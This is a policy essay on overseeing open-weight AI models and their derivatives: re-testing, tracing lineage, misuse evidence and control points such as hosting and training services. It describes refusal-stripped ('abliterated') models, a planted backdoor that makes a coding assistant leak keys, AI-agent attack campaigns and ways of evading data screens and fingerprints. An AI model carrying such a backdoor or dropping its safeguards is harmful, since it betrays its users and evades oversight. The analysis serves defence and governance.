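In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) proposed that the federal government should keep measuring open-weight models instead of settling the question of restrictions once and for all. The agency thought the evidence too thin to show that restrictions were justified, and also too thin to show that they never would be. Its proposal had three parts:

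1. Collect evidence on what the models can do and what risks and benefits they bring.
2. Compare that evidence with thresholds of concern.
3. Act through policy if the evidence calls for it.

For the first part, NTIA wanted the government to encourage and standardise audits, and to compel them if appropriate. It regarded closed models as a good indicator of what was coming. It also knew that models could be modified cheaply, and it expected the gap between the costs of customising a model and training one from scratch to keep widening.

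The order of the three parts is sensible because a government that chooses its threshold before it sees the results has less room to explain away a bad result. METR wanted something similar from OpenAI. As a compromise, METR suggested that companies that need to revise their thresholds as new tests appear could update them regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

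The proposal has not led to a working system. Zhang (2026) writes that governments recognise restricting the release of frontier open-weight models as one of their strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it. The US government has started a voluntary safety review for AI models, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He stresses that little is known about the programme. If he is right, the review leaves out the models that developers can't correct after release. A later section discusses whether governments should require tests before release.

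### When to test again

Tse and colleagues, writing for Z.AI and Concordia AI, propose that developers test again whenever something important changes, rather than rely on an earlier assessment. They call this delta evaluation because the developer retests only what the change affects. They name five kinds of change. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
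| Training data | The developer adds a large collection of scientific papers |
| Training after pretraining | The developer switches to a new form of reinforcement learning |
| Architecture | The new version has many more experts |
| Tools and agent abilities | The model can now run programs and browse the web |
| Form of release | A model that was only available through a hosted service becomes downloadable |

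The last change on the list, publishing the weights, is the most useful one to include. A developer may have tested a hosted model with its filters on and found it safe enough. Once the developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without those filters, so the earlier test no longer shows whether the model is safe enough.

But these are mostly changes that the developer makes. An outsider who publishes a better way to fine-tune an old model, or builds a new tool around it, doesn't set off any of them. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether trends in capability have shifted the right threshold for release. They also suggest watching for misuse of comparable hosted models, whose providers can still see what customers do. If customers start using a hosted model for a new kind of attack, someone should check whether open-weight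 models of similar ability could be used the same way.

A fuller list would therefore include events outside the developer's control, such as a new attack that beats the best result in the original audit, the publication of a specialist dataset, or the appearance of a derivative model whose maker spent more than the audit's budget. Someone other than the developer would have to watch for these events, because a company has little reason to keep testing a model it has replaced.

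Developers can't recall a model's weights after a bad re-test. In the scheme by Tse and colleagues, a model can move into the red zone, the category for unacceptable risk, after its release, but by then hosting sites, defenders and governments have to respond. A bad result would still be useful. If it shows that a popular model can now exploit a certain kind of flaw, security teams can fix that flaw before attackers use it, and the developer can hold back a stronger model that would have the same problem.

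### What regular re-testing would take

The cost depends almost entirely on how thorough the tests are. Suppose for simplicity that each of the 50 most downloaded derivatives in a given year costs as much to fine-tune as OpenAI's larger open model. Running the 59 cheap fine-tuning attempts on all 50 would cost about $22,000. Repeating OpenAI's exercise with $1 million of computing for each model would cost $50 million, excluding staff. A government institute could afford to run the cheap attempts on all 50 every month, but it could repeat OpenAI's exercise on only a handful of models.

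Casper and colleagues see a need for shared infrastructure that balances efficiency with thoroughness. Without it, every group that wants to test derivatives must work out on its own how to load and fine-tune each one.

Testers would also need a steady supply of new questions. OpenAI trained its model on several public biology datasets, including the questions from WMDP, and any modifier can do the same. A derivative's score on those questions may then show only that its maker trained the model on them. To avoid this for TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked experts with doctorates to write down protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. It received more than 100 protocols and kept 52, then set the baseline by having 12 experts answer questions about them. An institute that re-tests every year would have to keep its questions secret or keep paying for work like this.

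Bio-foundation models need different tests because they learn from biological data such as genetic sequences, and a quiz about laboratory methods would miss what makes them dangerous. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) propose testing how well these models represent viral sequences and predict both the effects of mutations and how virulent a virus will be. Their framework checks whether measures meant to limit such abilities hold up.

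Expensive re-tests should go first to derivatives that go beyond what the original audit explored, either because their makers spent more than the audit's budget or because they used data the auditors didn't have. Testers can't tell either of these from download counts. They would have to know which model a derivative descends from and what training it had at each stage, including any by earlier modifiers.

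## Finding and tracing derivatives

A tester can learn where a derivative came from by reading what its modifier wrote about it, or by looking for evidence in the model itself. Modifiers often write very little, so researchers have put a lot of work into the second approach. Both approaches work only on derivatives the tester can find.

### How many derivatives are public

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) describes an audit of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, each a page that holds one set of model files. There are fewer distinct models than repositories, because people often upload the same model several times at different levels of compression. Derivatives are harder to count, because the site relies on people who modify a model to name the one they started from.

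Some derivatives are openly labeled as lacking safeguards. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from about the end of 2025, Casper put their number at about 7,000, or roughly one repository in 300. He got the figure by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated". "Abliterated" is slang for a model whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights directly. In their paper, Casper and his colleagues say only that there are "thousands" of such models and link to the same two searches, so the paper doesn't independently confirm his figure.

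A name search like this counts five compressed copies of one uncensored model as five models, and it includes models whose makers tried and failed to remove the refusals. It also misses derivatives whose names don't indicate that they lack safeguards, including those that lost them by accident. The true number could be well above or below 7,000.

The most popular models come from a small group of developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026, or about one repository in 4,300. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 96 of them. The ranking doesn't show what share of all downloads the 500 account for.

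Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. A company's server may fetch the same file every time it restarts, which inflates the count, while a single download can be copied to a thousand machines.

None of these figures covers private derivatives or private use. The gap is probably largest for the people overseers most want to find. In his talk, Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material online. The foundation found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities to detect them.

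### What modifiers declare

Most public models come with a model card, a page that describes the model, its uses and its limits. Researchers at Google proposed the idea in 2019. On Hugging Face, the card begins with a short block of information that software can read. Someone who modifies a model can use this block to name the model they started from, the licence and the training datasets. If everyone filled it in accurately, a program could trace any derivative back to the first release.

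Nearly all of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had a card, but many of the cards were thin.

| What the researchers looked for | Models that had it | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

An acceptable use policy is the developer's list of what users must not do with the model. Even the 75.2% figure for safety overstates the coverage, because the safety text is often just a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without any description of how anyone tested it. The amount of governance information in a model card depended on who made the model and had almost no relation to how many people downloaded it.

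These were the most popular models, and many came from large companies with staff to write documentation, so a student's derivative is unlikely to have a better model card.

Testers most need to know about a derivative's training data, but only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the structured block of the model card, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Some of the other models' cards may describe the data outside that block, where a person could find it but a program might not.

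Cards also tend to leave out influences that didn't come through the weights. Suppose a modifier trains a Qwen model on answers generated by one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The card may correctly name Qwen as the original, but the derivative's habits, and perhaps some of its skills, came from Kimi. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. They propose a standard safety card that would list the upstream models, any synthetic data and the origin of the model's safety training. The card would help when modifiers are willing to fill it in.

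### How restrictions disappear from the record

Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as weapons work or surveillance, and expect the restriction to apply to derivatives. On Hugging Face, this depends on each person who modifies the model repeating the restriction when they upload a new version. If the first copies the original terms but the second chooses a standard open-source licence out of habit, whoever builds on the second version will probably never learn that a restriction existed.

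The audit of 2.1 million repositories measured how quickly this happens. Evidence of a restriction had a half-life of 1.31 derivation steps, where a step means one model made from another. The share that remains after n steps is therefore

share = 0.5^(n/1.31)

That gives 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. The curve fits the data closely (R² = 0.98). The audit found that at least 80% of descendants beyond seven generations were insufficiently documented.

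The half-life and the 41% loss at each step apply to restrictions, not to records of parentage. A model card can name the right parent and still omit the parent's terms. But an audit that follows declared links can't trace a model that declares no parent, and those models may well have the worst records.

Some breaks in the record are easy to spot. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists combinations of licences that shouldn't occur within one line of descent. Some licences forbid distributing modified versions, so a derivative with a different licence suggests that somebody ignored the terms or recorded them wrongly. A Responsible AI Licence normally passes its limits on use down to derivatives, so a derivative whose licence lacks those limits is another warning sign. A program could flag such cases for a person to check, but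 a model with a licensing problem may be harmless.

Records get worse again when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that licences written specifically for machine learning, including those that prohibit surveillance, carry over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. It advises rights holders who need people to comply to add contracts or controlled access, because a label alone is not enough.

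### Methods that don't rely on the modifier's word

Researchers and developers have other ways to determine where a model came from. These methods differ in what the checker needs and in how well they work after the model has been changed.

| Method | What the checker needs | Errors | After fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of two models | The weights of both | The checker sets the rate of false matches; missed matches depend on how much the model has changed | Designed for this | Mixed descent is largely unsolved |
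| Family tree | The weights of every model in the tree | No general rate | Designed for this | Assumes one parent per model |
| Planted question and answer | The ability to question the model | False matches can be very rare; no general rate for missed ones | May disappear | May disappear |
| Planted pattern in the weights | The weights and the secret pattern | As above | Some patterns survive | May disappear |
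| Cryptographic signature | The file and the developer's public key | Almost none | Fails by design | Fails by design |

### Testing two models for common descent

Training starts from random numbers, so the function each unit in a network ends up with depends on chance. If two companies separately train models of the same design, any resemblance between unit 17 in one and unit 17 in the other would be coincidental. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little and keeps the units in the same positions, so each unit in a derivative still corresponds to the unit in the same position in the original.

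Casper and colleagues cite two teams, led by Zhu and Nikolic, that turned descent into a question for statistics. One way to run such a test is as follows:

1. Compare the weights of each unit in the first model with those of the unit in the same position in the second, and calculate an overall similarity score.
2. Shuffle the units of the second model, adjusting the connections so that the model still behaves exactly as before, and calculate the score again.
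3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often a shuffled version matches the first model at least as well as the unshuffled one did.

If the checker makes T shuffles and k of them do at least as well, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

This p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the two models are unrelated. If none of 999 shuffles does as well as the original order, p is 0.001. Testing a single pair of models takes little compute, but it requires both sets of weights, and this simple version works only if the two models have the same design.

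A false-match rate of one in a thousand is low enough to settle a dispute about two models but too high for a search of Hugging Face. A checker who compared one original with all 2,142,823 repositories would expect about 2,100 false matches, if the test could run on all of them. To expect fewer than one, the checker would need a false-match rate below about 5 in 10 million. They could run the quick test on every repository and then a much stricter one on the models that matched.

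The rate of missed matches depends on how much a derivative differs from its original, so no single figure applies. A short LoRA run leaves an obvious resemblance, but very long training on new data reduces it. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can also defeat some of these tests. Casper and colleagues list such cases among the problems that will need more robust methods.

### Recovering a family tree

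A match between two models shows that they are related but not how. One may derive from the other, or both may derive from a third. Horwitz and co-authors reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone.

The first step is to measure how far apart the models' weights are. Suppose the distance is 2 between models A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. The shortest links that connect all three are A–B and B–C, so B is probably in the middle. But three histories fit those links. Someone may have made B from A and then C from B, B from C and then A from B, or both A and C from B.

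Working out which of two related models came first requires a property that changes in a consistent direction during training. Horwitz and co-authors used the number of unusually large or small weights. Upload dates are another clue, though people sometimes publish an older model after a newer one.

Mapping a whole site this way is much more work. Comparing every pair among 2.1 million repositories would take about 2.3 trillion comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Casper and colleagues conclude that current methods and infrastructure can't do it. A partial map looks more manageable. If a site received 3,000 uploads a day and compared each with 500 well-known originals, it would need 1.5 million comparisons, each taking fairly little compute. That would find direct descendants of the well-known models but miss those of obscure ones.

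Merging causes a deeper problem because a merged model has at least two parents, and a tree allows each model only one. Existing methods mostly ignore this, though merged models are increasingly common. Overseers would also want to know how much each parent contributed, but the methods aren't precise enough to measure this.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, leaves no inherited weights to compare. Kuditipudi and co-authors developed a method that infers whether one model descends from another without access to the weights. Casper and colleagues think this method might eventually work between models of different designs.

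### Marks that developers plant

A developer can also put a mark in a model before releasing it. The simplest watermarks use software that nudges the model's choice of words as it writes, so that the text contains a statistical pattern a detector can find later. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software.

A more durable mark has to be part of the weights. One kind, often called a fingerprint, is a secret behaviour. The developer trains the model to give a particular odd answer to a particular odd question, and later asks a suspected derivative the same question. Unlike comparing weights, this can work on a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers.

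False matches can be extremely rare. Suppose that a developer plants ten questions, and that an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to each. If the chances are independent, the probability that the unrelated model gives at least three of the ten is about

120 × 0.001³ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

or one in eight million. The developer can therefore identify a derivative that has forgotten seven of the ten answers, but not one that has forgotten them all.

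The other kind of mark is a faint pattern spread through the weights. A checker who knows the pattern looks for it directly in the weights, so this method requires a copy of them.

Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output could become undetectable after ordinary changes to the model (fine-tuning, merging, compression or the deletion of some weights). Some patterns in the weights are considerably harder to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can still remove them. Researchers have no standard test of how well either kind of mark survives several changes in a row, which many public derivatives undergo.

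Marks can only help trace future releases, because developers can't add them to copies that people have already downloaded. There is little sign that developers have started using them. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten popular language models released in 2025 and found no mention of any technique for tracing them. Some developers may use marks without saying so, since a mark is easier to remove once people know about it. Tse and colleagues cite developers who acknowledge that methods for monitoring models after release are underdeveloped.

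### Signatures and proofs

A cryptographic signature shows only whether a file is exactly the one its developer published. The developer runs the file through a function that produces a short code, then signs the code with a private key. Anyone can recalculate the code from their own copy and check it against the signature with the developer's public key. If even one weight has changed, the codes won't match.

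A signature check catches changes that ordinary tests would almost certainly miss. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger, in a small Qwen model. When the model encountered the trigger while working as a coding assistant, it handed over the project's passwords and keys. In another experiment, which Help Net Security also describes, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Someone who tested either model without knowing the trigger would probably find nothing wrong, but the model would immediately fail the signature check.

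However, the original developer's signature can't identify a derivative. A fine-tuned Llama fails the check against Meta's signature, but so does any unrelated file. A modifier could sign the derivative along with a statement of which model it came from, and the next modifier could do the same. Overseers would then have a chain of statements that nobody could secretly alter. The signatures would show who made each statement, but a modifier could still sign a false one.

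Proof of training is meant to close that gap. A modifier would publish a cryptographic proof that a given training process produced the model, without necessarily revealing the data. In principle, the proof could show that the modifier excluded a certain kind of harmful data. Such proofs currently require far too much computation for a large pretraining run. Fine-tuning involves much less data, so proofs might become practical there first, but the model is still large and the modifier would have to cooperate. Casper and colleagues expect such proofs to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

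### Origin and capability

Knowing which model a derivative came from doesn't show what the derivative can do. A test of common descent could give the same result for two derivatives of the same original, even if one was fine-tuned on Swahili folk tales and the other on a laboratory's unpublished notes about pathogens.

The size of the change to a model's weights is also a poor guide to how dangerous the model has become. In the backdoor experiment, changing 0.02% of the weights was enough to make a model dangerous to its users, while a long training run on harmless text can change far more and add no danger. Testers can use a family tree to find which earlier audit to look up, but it doesn't show how much the modifiers spent or what data they used.

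Even so, knowing the origin saves a lot of work. If researchers find a serious flaw in a popular model, they can use a family tree to identify which derivatives probably share it and whose users to warn. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications rely on a few original models, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. Testers can also prioritize descendants of the most capable originals and spend little time on compressed copies. And if a derivative is said to come from a weak model but matches a much stronger one, someone should find out why.

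### Evidence from misuse

People sometimes discover private derivatives through the harm they do. Casper and colleagues cite research that has identified variants of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Such evidence usually comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, the information that security companies publish about attackers and their methods.

Neither source is well organised for the purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One recurring problem was that organisations share too little information about incidents and their models' components. Experts also repeatedly asked for more guidance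 on methods, including incident monitoring.

NIST limited its report to monitoring a particular AI system in use and left out how models spread. That scope suits a bank or hospital checking whether its own system still works, but it is little help to someone trying to find derivatives whose users don't want to be found.

An investigation can reveal a lot about attackers but little about the model they used, as happened with the October 2026 campaign that used a DeepSeek model. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's findings. A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China used a tool called ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into the systems of nine of them and continued to operate there. CrowdStrike also recovered transcripts that showed a human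 operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points.

ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because DeepSeek both publishes its models' weights and sells access to the models on its own servers. Published accounts of the attack don't establish which of these the group used, or whether anyone had altered the model. The use of ARTEX doesn't show that the group worked from downloaded weights, because the tool's documentation suggests that it can also connect to hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

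The planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. A provider could have noticed this activity only if the agents ran on its hosted service.

Attackers may not need to alter DeepSeek's models to get around refusals. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, told Bloomberg that the models are popular with Chinese hackers partly because people can customise them and partly because they have "very low cyber guardrails". TeamT5 had no record of an attack with the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thought cost too much for hackers to run. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the firm couldn't always tell which model a group had used. In one case, TeamT5 could say only that the model was Chinese and probably DeepSeek.

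Investigators have this trouble because they usually see the attack from the victim's side. In a separate campaign described by the security company Kaspersky, the model ran on the attackers' server and sent commands to ordinary software on the victim's network. The victim could record the commands but had no access to the model's weights. Speed can suggest that a machine is running the attack, as when Google's researchers saw ARTEX carry out 27 actions in 23 seconds, but it doesn't identify the model or show whether someone had fine-tuned it.

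The most detailed evidence tends to come from attackers' mistakes. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from several groups. Other researchers found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a small company that sold hacking tools, and the screenshots showed its staff consulting ChatGPT. This evidence over-represents careless attackers and can give a false impression of which models are most dangerous.

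Overseers would learn more about derivatives if incident reports recorded whether the model ran on a hosted service, which original it came from and whether anyone had changed its weights. Investigators can rarely learn the last two from logs, which contain only the name the operator gave the model. If they recover the model file from an attacker's server, they can compute its hash and compare it with that of the published original. If the hashes differ, they can use a test of common descent to identify the model the attackers started from, and they can test the altered version directly.

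## Hosting sites, training services and computing power as points of control

Even a derivative model that nobody has traced must be stored, trained and run on someone's hardware. Unless its maker owns all of that hardware, other businesses are involved, and they can see some of what the original developer can't.

| Business | What it can see | What it can refuse or remove | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
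| Site that hosts weights | Files, descriptions, accounts and download counts | An upload, a file or an account | Copies on other sites, and everything people do after downloading |
| Company that runs open models for customers | Requests, answers and accounts | A model, a request, an answer or a customer | People who run the model themselves |
| Service that fine-tunes on request | The training data, the finished model and the account | A dataset, a job or the export of the result | Whatever happens after export |
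| Provider of rented chips | Who pays, for which machines and for how long | A customer | What the machines compute, and any machine the modifier owns |

### The deepfake variants on Civitai

The best-documented test of hosting sites concerns image models that people have fine-tuned to depict real individuals, often for pornography. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports 34,439 variants on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. At least 80% were LoRA corrections. Some makers had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one online tutorial, a maker could get a result in 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

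The tag doesn't prove that each variant was for sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, and 14 depicted performers in adult films.

Civitai's rule covered the pictures on the site, including the samples that advertise a model, but it didn't expressly prohibit models of real people made without their consent. A maker could therefore post a variant with innocent samples, and people who downloaded it could use it to make prohibited pictures elsewhere. Hugging Face's rule did cover such models. In a smaller sample of well-used variants from two model families, Hawkins and colleagues counted 1,884 deepfake variants on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, or about 18% and 4% of the models they examined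 on each site. The sites' rules may explain part of the difference, but the sites also attract different users, and the researchers had to filter the two samples differently.

The 197 were on Hugging Face despite the rule, apparently because the site mostly waited for complaints. Civitai did better where it checked uploads itself. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variant on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

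### What changed the rules, and where the variants went

Card payment companies did more to change the rules at Civitai, a site that hosts AI models, than the people depicted in its images had. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor and stopped taking card payments on 23 May 2025. That month, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing the payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

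Users had started organising before the ban. They downloaded the banned variants and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, but it too restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* again attributes this to pressure from payment companies.

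Many variants also went to an archive site that publishes no content rules. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models across eight sites, all advertised by their makers for purposes that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict, from sexual content to copyright infringement. The total counts each version and each copy separately. Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before the ban on depicting real people, and a large batch of its variants appeared on the archive the next day. Of the 8,318 variants the researchers found on the archive, 997 had disappeared from Civitai.

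*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports a much higher figure, based on posts from a forum where users ask strangers to make sexual images of people they name or photograph. Nearly all the sexual model variants that users linked to were on a single archive, and 63% of those had been deleted from their original site at least once. The two figures probably differ because Wang and colleagues also counted many cartoon characters and other material that Civitai had little reason to remove.

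The archive doesn't store most of the files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which just 424 accounts had uploaded. About 80% of those repositories had no description or an empty one, so visitors had nothing to report. The researchers want sites to share the hashes of models they remove, which would let Hugging Face recognise a file that Civitai had banned. This should work against archivists, because they want exact copies. If somebody alters the file at all, the hash no longer matches, and the site needs the slower tests of whether one model was derived from another.

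Nobody has measured how much the ban reduced the number of deepfakes people made. Finding a variant probably takes more effort than before, which matters for users with a passing interest. But the targets and tools have also changed. In early 2026, 56% of the sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified showed people who weren't celebrities, and current tools can work from a single photograph. A ban on models of named people doesn't restrict general models that can undress anyone.

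### The current rules at Hugging Face and ModelScope

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows, and any sexual content involving minors. Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of misuse, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary from May 2026. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, and users can appeal by email. Another clause lets the company act on other kinds of content as machine learning advances, with consent as a "core value".

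ModelScope, a large Chinese hosting site, has broader rules than Hugging Face on some subjects. Wang and colleagues found that it prohibits or restricts every kind of sexual content they looked for, as well as political misinformation, for which they found no rule at Hugging Face. Hugging Face restricts violent content and models that promote drugs or crime, and they found no equivalent rules at ModelScope. Both sites restrict likenesses of real people. The researchers found 621 of their variants on Hugging Face and only 20 on ModelScope, though their search used terms from other sites and may have missed some.

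These rules deal mainly with what a model depicts or promotes. In these summaries, neither site's rules set a limit on dangerous capability, such as a virology test score above which a derivative must be removed. Tse and colleagues note that TC260, a Chinese standards body, has recommended that developers and hosting communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security duties. US law now gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, 2026, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*), but that duty does not cover the models that make such images.

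### How far the case carries over to language models

The deepfake case shows that removing a file comes too late once enough people want to keep it. I see no reason why this would be different for language models, though other parts of the case apply to them less well.

A moderator can recognise most deepfake variants from the name and sample pictures, because their makers want people to find them. But a language model fine-tuned on pathogen research may look the same on its page whether a vaccine laboratory or someone planning an attack made it. A site could remove thousands of models labelled "uncensored" in an afternoon by searching for the word. Their makers would then choose other names, and the site would also have removed models that safety researchers use.

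GitHub's approach to reviewing projects might help with unclear cases, though it mainly hosts software. Under GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, staff judge a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it, what they tell users in its documentation and which sites it links to. This could let staff distinguish a tool for testing a company's own servers from the same tool sold for breaking into other people's. But reviewing each project by hand would be slow on a site as large as Hugging Face.

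Hosting sites have more control over the largest models because their size makes them hard to share elsewhere. A correction for an image model is small enough to pass around on a forum, but Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, and few volunteers will keep a spare copy online for strangers. However, someone who trains only a correction to a large model can publish that small file by itself on any file-sharing site, while the original model stays legitimately on Hugging Face.

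How much a ban helps depends mostly on the kind of harm it targets. A ban that halves the number of people who make deepfakes spares many victims, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon will search harder for a banned model than the average Civitai user.

MacCarthy is more optimistic. He argues that people have to get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company like Amazon, and that a US ban could reach both. Outlawed models would then circulate in secret, he says, and ordinary companies wouldn't use them. He is probably right about ordinary companies, but the Civitai users showed in about a month what a motivated group can do. MacCarthy himself says that the real enforcement problem is facilities outside US jurisdiction.

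### Companies that run open models for customers

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, by sending requests to a company that runs it for them. That company is in roughly the same position as the developer of a hosted model, and it can also decide which derivatives to offer.

Some companies aren't selective about which models they offer. Wang and colleagues checked two companies that sell access to image models and found 3,930 of the variants they had identified as harmful-purpose. Runware offered all but two of them. The companies don't publish usage figures, so we can't tell how often customers used these variants.

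Hugging Face also runs models, through a feature called Spaces, where developers post working demonstrations. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing Spaces a computer-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, and only 3% of all the Spaces it audited had any check on their output. AI Forensics also put up a dummy editing tool that produced nothing and recorded what people asked for. It received 1,081 submissions in a week, of which 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones targeted a minor.

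The lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, told IBTimes UK that Hugging Face leaves safeguards to each developer and has none at platform level (*Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*). AI Forensics recommends filtering both the requests and the resulting images. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator.

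Filters work much better on a provider's server than in a file that users download, because customers can't switch them off. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues collected (the rest were LoRA corrections), only 45 came with the standard safety filter, and eight of those included instructions for switching it off.

A company that sees misuse may not act on it. In 2023 the company OctoML generated images from prompts typed by Civitai's users. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* says that OctoML's executives had acknowledged that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML at first kept Civitai as a customer and added safeguards. It did not end the relationship until days after the press investigation, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

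For the largest language models, these companies are probably the most useful point of control. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, and a company that monitors usage can easily spot an attacker whose agents process more than a billion tokens in one intrusion. The attacker can avoid this monitoring by running the model himself on a rented server, or by finding a company abroad that doesn't monitor usage.

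### What a training service can check

A service such as Tinker receives the customer's examples, runs the training and stores the resulting model until the customer exports it, so it has three opportunities to detect a dangerous training job.

A training service can screen customers' data before training. A program searches the examples for signs of, say, weapons work, and a person reads whatever it flags. This is hard because dangerous jobs are presumably rare. Suppose that a service handles 100,000 jobs a month and that 20 of them are attempts to build something dangerous. A screen that catches 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 18 bad jobs and about 1,000 innocent ones. At half an hour each, reviewing them would keep about three people busy full time. Customers can also evade screening, because training data with no openly harmful text can still undo a model's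 safety training.

Testing the finished model can catch what the data screen missed. The service has both the original model and the fine-tuned one, so it can ask them the same questions and compare the answers. A virology test of 322 questions, at 1,000 tokens per answer, would cost about $5 even at Moonshot's price for its largest model. That is cheap for a company, but it would add about two-thirds to the price of a $7.40 training job.

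A training service deciding whether to withhold a fine-tuned model would learn more by checking for a sharp rise in dangerous knowledge than by checking for weaker refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident, so withholding every model with weaker refusals would turn away many customers who had done nothing wrong. A customer could also export a model with its refusals intact and remove them elsewhere for a few dollars. A sharp rise in dangerous knowledge is rarer and harder to reproduce, but it doesn't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone with worse intentions.

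To do that, the service needs to know who the customer is. It could ask for proof of identity, an employer or institution, and an account of what the model is for. A service with open sign-up, such as Tinker, could leave sign-up open but ask for proof of identity before a customer exports a model in which a test has found a worrying change. Until it is exported, the model stays on the service's machines, where the service can filter its answers or delete it.

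Wang and colleagues recommend that training platforms vet the data and the resulting model before anyone publishes it. Many training jobs happen outside these platforms. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the rewards that Civitai users offered for custom work and found that most were for LoRA corrections. Wang and colleagues found one operation that had completed 914 commissions for custom image models. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can set up a similar service and decide what, if anything, to screen.

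### Identity checks for rented computing power

A company that rents out chips knows less about its customers' work than a training service does. It sees the account, the payment, the type of machine and the hours of use. The customer installs the software and loads the data, and the provider usually has no legitimate reason to read either. Banks and hospitals rent such machines on the understanding that the provider won't.

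Proposals for overseeing rented computing power focus on the customer. They borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who holds an account. A provider would verify a customer's identity and find out who controls a company that rents on someone else's behalf. It would also keep records, refuse people on official lists and report unusually large training runs to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules of this kind for American cloud companies with foreign customers, including a requirement to report large models that could assist cyberattacks.

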